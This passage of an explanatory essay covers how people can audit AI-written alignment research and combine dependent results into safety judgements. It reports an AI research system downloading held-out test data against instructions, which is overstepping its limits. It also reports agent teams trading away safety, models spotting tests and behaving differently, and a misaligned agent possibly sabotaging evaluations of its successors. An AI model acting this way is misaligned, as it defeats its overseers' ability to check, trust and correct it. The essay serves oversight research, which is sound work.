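Queen and colleagues then gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and they found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the research record and an AI agent to search it, and they found an average of 3.5. With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain, and the study can't separate the effect of the record from that of the AI agent. The audit agent also found a real problem in the research. The system had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. The team returned to a point saved before the download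 and continued under tighter restrictions.

The record should include failed runs, so an auditor can see how many methods the agent tried. Software that the agents can't alter should keep the record and link each result to the code that produced it. In Chen and colleagues' study, the monitor approved one version of the code, and the evaluator did not score the method if the agent had changed any of that code after approval.

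Auditors make mistakes too. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that the organisers of one reproduction project had to withdraw a claim that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Authors should therefore have a chance to reply before anyone acts on an audit.

### Questioning the authors

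The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tried a different check in August 2026. Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief and a co-author of the study of hidden pitfalls, picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to discuss them. Shah published the results in September. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports them in detail.

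Authors attended for seven papers. For three, they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or where it supported a claim in the abstract. For another three, they could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The seventh paper's author answered every question, but then acknowledged a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions.

Shah chose the ten papers informally from ones already facing rejection, so the results don't show how common such authors are. The meetings were also time-consuming, taking 20 to 25 hours for eight papers.

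*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár et al., 2026), which Shah also co-wrote, tested an automated version in which a language model writes and marks an exam about the paper. Thirty-one researchers took one exam on their own paper and one on an unfamiliar paper. If one exam of each kind were picked at random, the one on the researcher's own paper would score higher about 90% of the time. But a pass mark strict enough to catch most non-authors would also fail about one real author in five. Payan and colleagues point out that understanding a paper doesn't prove that its author checked it or that it is correct.

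This is an even bigger limitation with AI authors. An agent can usually explain its paper fluently whether or not the results are right, so a fluent answer is weak evidence about its research. Two of the people who failed TMLR's basic questions later sent written answers, which a detection program classed as entirely AI-generated.

It is more useful to ask an agent questions whose answers can be checked against its logs, such as how many methods it tried, why it dropped a dataset, or which result would have changed its conclusion. In one of TMLR's meetings, an author unintentionally described changing the analysis until the result became statistically significant, and an agent might reveal the same thing.

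The exam could also test the person who approves an agent's work. If she can't explain how someone checked the main result, her approval adds little assurance that the result is correct. Nobody has tested the exam for this purpose.

### Naming who is responsible

When several agents write a paper together, each may assume that another has checked all of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with teams of Claude models. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

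In most cases, teams of agents sacrificed safety more than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software built by one agent. With two older models, the gaps were only about one point and five points.

The researchers then tried ways to close the gap. The most reliable was to have the manager write a safety specification and name one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety.

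Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished software, notice harm and try to fix it, and these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fitted less well in a second task, recommending news articles.

Neither task involved writing research papers, and all the models came from Anthropic. Still, the results suggest that a team of AI authors should make one agent responsible for the whole paper being correct. That agent should run the full experiment, compare the results with the text, and be able to block the paper. It may share the other agents' blind spots, so a named person also has to answer for the decision to rely on the work.

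### A staged audit

Some research systems already include staged checks. *ARIS* (2026) has a different model inspect the experiments, then checks whether the evidence supports each claim, and finally checks the wording of the paper. *ScientistOne* (2026) compares a finished paper with its code, scores and references. An overseer also has to decide where people come in. This is one possible plan for the 1,000 papers:

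| Stage | Who checks what | What triggers a wider audit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the research | The developer names a responsible person and a lead agent for each team. Software saves plans, code, logs and failed runs. | If a record is missing or altered, people check that agent's other papers. | Chen and colleagues used frozen plans and hidden tests. Srinivasan and colleagues tested lead agents on other tasks. |
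| 2. Screening | A model from a different company compares all 1,000 papers with their records. | If the number of flagged papers changes sharply, people check more of the cleared ones. | Several studies tested similar audits on planted or known errors. The trigger is only proposed. |
| 3. Flagged papers | People check all 220, and the authors can reply. | If a flaw is in shared code or data, people check every paper that uses it. | Queen and colleagues ran a small trial of people with an audit agent. The rest is only proposed. |
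| 4. Cleared papers | People check the 40 important papers and 40 random ones, with planted errors mixed in. Two people read some of them separately. | If too many papers are flawed, or checkers miss too many planted errors, people draw a larger sample. | The statistics are well established, but their use on AI-written research is only proposed. |
| 5. Before a release | An independent team tries to break the results that the decision relies on. | If a result fails, the developer stops relying on it and rechecks related work. | Only proposed. |

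The developer should set the limits before anyone sees the results. A rule that any flaw in the random sample triggers a wider audit would be too sensitive, because a sample of 40 papers would contain at least one flaw about 95% of the time in this example. If the limit were 5% instead, three flaws in 40 papers (7.5%) would lead people to draw another random sample of, say, 100 papers. A batch with a true flaw rate of only 4% would also produce three or more flaws in 40 papers about one time in five, so it is worth checking another 100 to find out whether the true rate is above the limit.

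If an agent revises a rejected paper, the new version should go through the screen again and have the same chance of random selection as any other paper, because the agent may have fixed only the errors it was told about.

At roughly three hours per paper, about what Shah's meetings took, the 300 initial checks would take 900 hours, while checking the whole batch would take 3,000. If the checkers notice 70% of flaws, they will catch 98 of the 140 flawed papers that the screen flagged and about eight of the 11 flawed papers among the cleared ones they read. That leaves about 94 flawed papers among the 894 that pass, or roughly one in ten.

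## Can many checked results be added up into a safety judgement?

About one in ten of the papers that passed the staged audit would still contain a serious flaw. Even if people could remove all the flawed papers, a developer would still have to combine the sound ones into an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues define this assessment as the probability that the next AI agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). It might be a detailed risk report or just one person's judgement. Either way, it should be calibrated, so that about 95% of the systems given a 95% chance of being safe are safe.

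Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each states a 20% chance that its theory of how models behave is mistaken. The chance that all ten papers rely on a mistaken theory is about one in ten million if their theories are unrelated, but 20% if they all use the same one. A reviewer of a single paper would find nothing wrong with it, because the error arises only when somebody combines the papers.

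### Ten favourable results

Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 1. In each of ten experiments, a safe system is certain to get a favourable result, and an unsafe one has a one-in-three chance of getting one. A favourable result is three times as likely if the system is safe, so by Bayes' rule it triples the odds that it is safe. If the experiments are independent, ten favourable results raise those odds to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 0.002%.

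Now suppose that all ten experiments assume the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. There is a 20% chance that this is false, in which case even an unsafe system will do well in every test. The chance of ten favourable results is now:

- **If the system is safe:** 1
- **If the system is unsafe:** 0.8 × (1/59,049) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20001

The first figure is about five times the second, so the odds that the system is safe are only 5 to 1. The chance that it is unsafe is one in six, nearly 10,000 times higher than before.

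The 20% is invented, but there are real reasons to doubt this assumption. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response. It also reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If safe and unsafe models are equally likely to pass an evaluation, a pass doesn't change the odds that a model is safe, however often the developer repeats the evaluation.

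### Why more papers may add little

With the shared assumption, the odds after n favourable results are:

odds = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 3ⁿ)

| Favourable results | Odds if independent | Odds with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 100 | more than 10⁴⁷ to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

The first three papers account for most of the increase in the odds that the system is safe, and the last 90 add almost nothing. The odds can never exceed 5 to 1, because an unsafe system always has at least a 20% chance of passing every check. More papers of the same kind cannot raise that limit, but a study that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 20% to 5% would raise it to 20 to 1.

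Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, often very few. This also applies to a panel of reviewers who make the same mistakes.

### What the papers have in common

The AI agents that write the papers may share weights and training data. If developers trained them against the same reward model (a program that scores their answers), they may also have learned its biases. Ten papers by copies of one agent can therefore repeat a mistake that ten human teams might make only once or twice.

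Papers can also share a benchmark. If a popular honesty test misses models that lie consistently, every paper that relies on it will miss them too. Shared concepts are harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all accept the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong about scheming, even if they use different data and methods.

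Finally, the same people may review all the papers and overlook the same kind of flaw each time.

Comparing papers in pairs won't reveal every connection, because a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. Similarly, when two people each toss a fair coin, seeing one result doesn't help you guess whether the coins match, but you know once you see both. Comparing every pair among 1,000 papers would also take 499,500 comparisons, and checking larger groups would take more.

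The connections between results can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training. If the next model learns to do so, the conclusions of those papers could all stop holding at once.

### Mapping the connections

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation already combine evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a tool these engineers use, the Bayesian network. It is a diagram whose arrows show which claims affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each claim. In the ten-paper example, an arrow would run from the shared assumption to every result, so changing the assumption's probability would change the probability of all ten results at once.

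Bowkis and colleagues cite *Assurance 2.0* (2020) for this idea, but Bloomfield and Rushby, who wrote it, were more cautious. They thought people could seldom provide credible figures for all the tables, and they recommended the networks mainly for exploring the effect of changing the figures.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a software testing example in which a faulty specification can lead to both faulty software and a faulty oracle, the program that decides whether the software has passed. With their invented figures, incorrect software passed its tests 33% of the time. This fell to 13% when they required evidence that the specification was easy to test. The figures themselves mean little, but working through the example showed that the oracle was a weak point.

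There is little evidence that the final numbers from such methods are reliable. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, published by NASA, found that researchers usually support their techniques with a plausible example instead of an experiment or historical study. One of their objections is that averaging can hide a serious weakness. If an argument has 19 claims at 95% confidence and one at 5%, the average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound, so they would already have rejected the weak claim. Their reply is reasonable for ordinary software, but in alignment research the human judgement needed to identify the weak claim may be flawed.

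The work involved may also put people off. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that applying a Bayesian-network method to an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would take 480 decisions and 14 hours. They calculated the time rather than measuring it, and allowed five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. Checking one AI-written paper might take three hours. Their model also has no links between branches of the argument, so the 14 hours leave out the time needed to work out what the branches have in common.

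Writing out the argument can reveal gaps even without numbers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an argument that a system can't cause harm by scheming because it lacks stealth and awareness of its situation. The argument did not show that every route to harm requires those abilities. More tests of stealth, however accurate, would not have filled that gap. The full safety case filled it by listing the routes to harm separately and adding controls for them.

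### When every claim has to hold

Dependence doesn't always make an assessment too optimistic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, which Barrett and colleagues thought would be very hard.

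That calculation assumes that the components are independent. If each had a 90% chance of being true, all seven would hold only 48% of the time, but if they were always either all true or all false, the figure would be 90%. A common cause therefore makes the overall judgement more likely to be right when every claim has to hold, but it weakens the evidence when several results are supposed to back each other up. An assessor needs to know which claims must all hold and which results are meant to support each other, as well as how strongly they are related.

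Barrett and colleagues also suggest having language models play the experts who estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models might share errors with one another and with the agents that did the research.

### Seeking different kinds of evidence

In the ten-paper example, one favourable result that doesn't depend on the shared assumption would raise the odds from 5:1 to 15:1, far more than another 90 papers of the original kind would. An overseer could look for such evidence by combining behavioural tests with studies of a model's internal workings, or by asking a team with different models and benchmarks to try to refute the result.

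The gain depends on how independent the pieces of evidence are. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 10%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the analysis finds only problems that testing would also have found, the confidence stays at 95%.

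In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an argument that combined testing with a formal proof. In one plausible case, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. But independence was hard to achieve, because an error in the specification could undermine both the tests and the proof. Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can lower confidence.

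A variation on the ten-paper example shows how this could happen. Suppose a safe system passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, but the tests have a 20% chance of being broken, in which case every system passes. The odds that the system is safe are 3.5 to 1 after three passes in a row, but only 1.5 to 1 after 20. A safe system would pass 20 working tests in a row only 12% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the tests are broken. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

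Nobody seems to have measured how much different kinds of alignment evidence overlap. For example, if researchers used answers that an honesty benchmark had classed as lies to train a probe that detects signs of lying inside a model, the probe and the benchmark could both miss the same consistently lying model.

### Condensing a body of research

Another way to simplify the assessment is to use fewer papers. An overseer could ask an agent to choose the most important ones, but would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an agent carries out a small number of new studies that capture what the whole body of research has found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn the new studies a higher score.

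At three hours each, people could check ten such studies in 30 hours. There would also be fewer connections to map.

However, the score rewards agreement with the original papers whether or not those papers are right. If all 1,000 rest on the false assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, new studies that rely on the same assumption could get a perfect score. An overseer would need to ask separately for studies that test the original papers' assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues have not tested compactification. They also suggest testing how well agents predict sets of related events, which would show whether the agents can combine dependent evidence at all.

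### Will later research correct the mistake?

Science often recovers from errors like these, and Carlsmith is optimistic about empirical alignment research partly because of that record. Bowkis and colleagues agree that later work has often corrected bad judgements, but they say this happens more reliably in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. A field can also become less reliable for a time, and its members may not be able to tell.

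Their main objection remains that a developer may release a dangerous system before the correction arrives. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts this with AI capabilities research, where developers can measure success by revenue and try again after a failure.

A developer could also correct a mistake after release by withdrawing the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to managing risk throughout a system's life. But withdrawal has to be fast enough. Barrett and colleagues considered a plan to withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. Bloomfield and Rushby report estimates of 48% confidence that monitoring would detect new attacks within a day, 81% that the developer would then update the safety case within five days, and 56% that it would take the system offline within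 another day. Together these give a 22% chance that the whole plan works. The estimates are subjective and concern cyberattacks, but they show how easily a sensible plan can fail.

Learning from mistakes will be harder with systems that can hide their intentions. Developers plan to use each generation of agents to help assess the next, so a mistake could also damage the evidence needed to correct it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could sabotage those evaluations and pass its misalignment on to its successor. People still make the major release decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect agents to be able to run the whole process between 2027 and 2028. If five successive agents each had an independent one-in-six chance of being unsafe, the chance that all five were safe would be about 40%.
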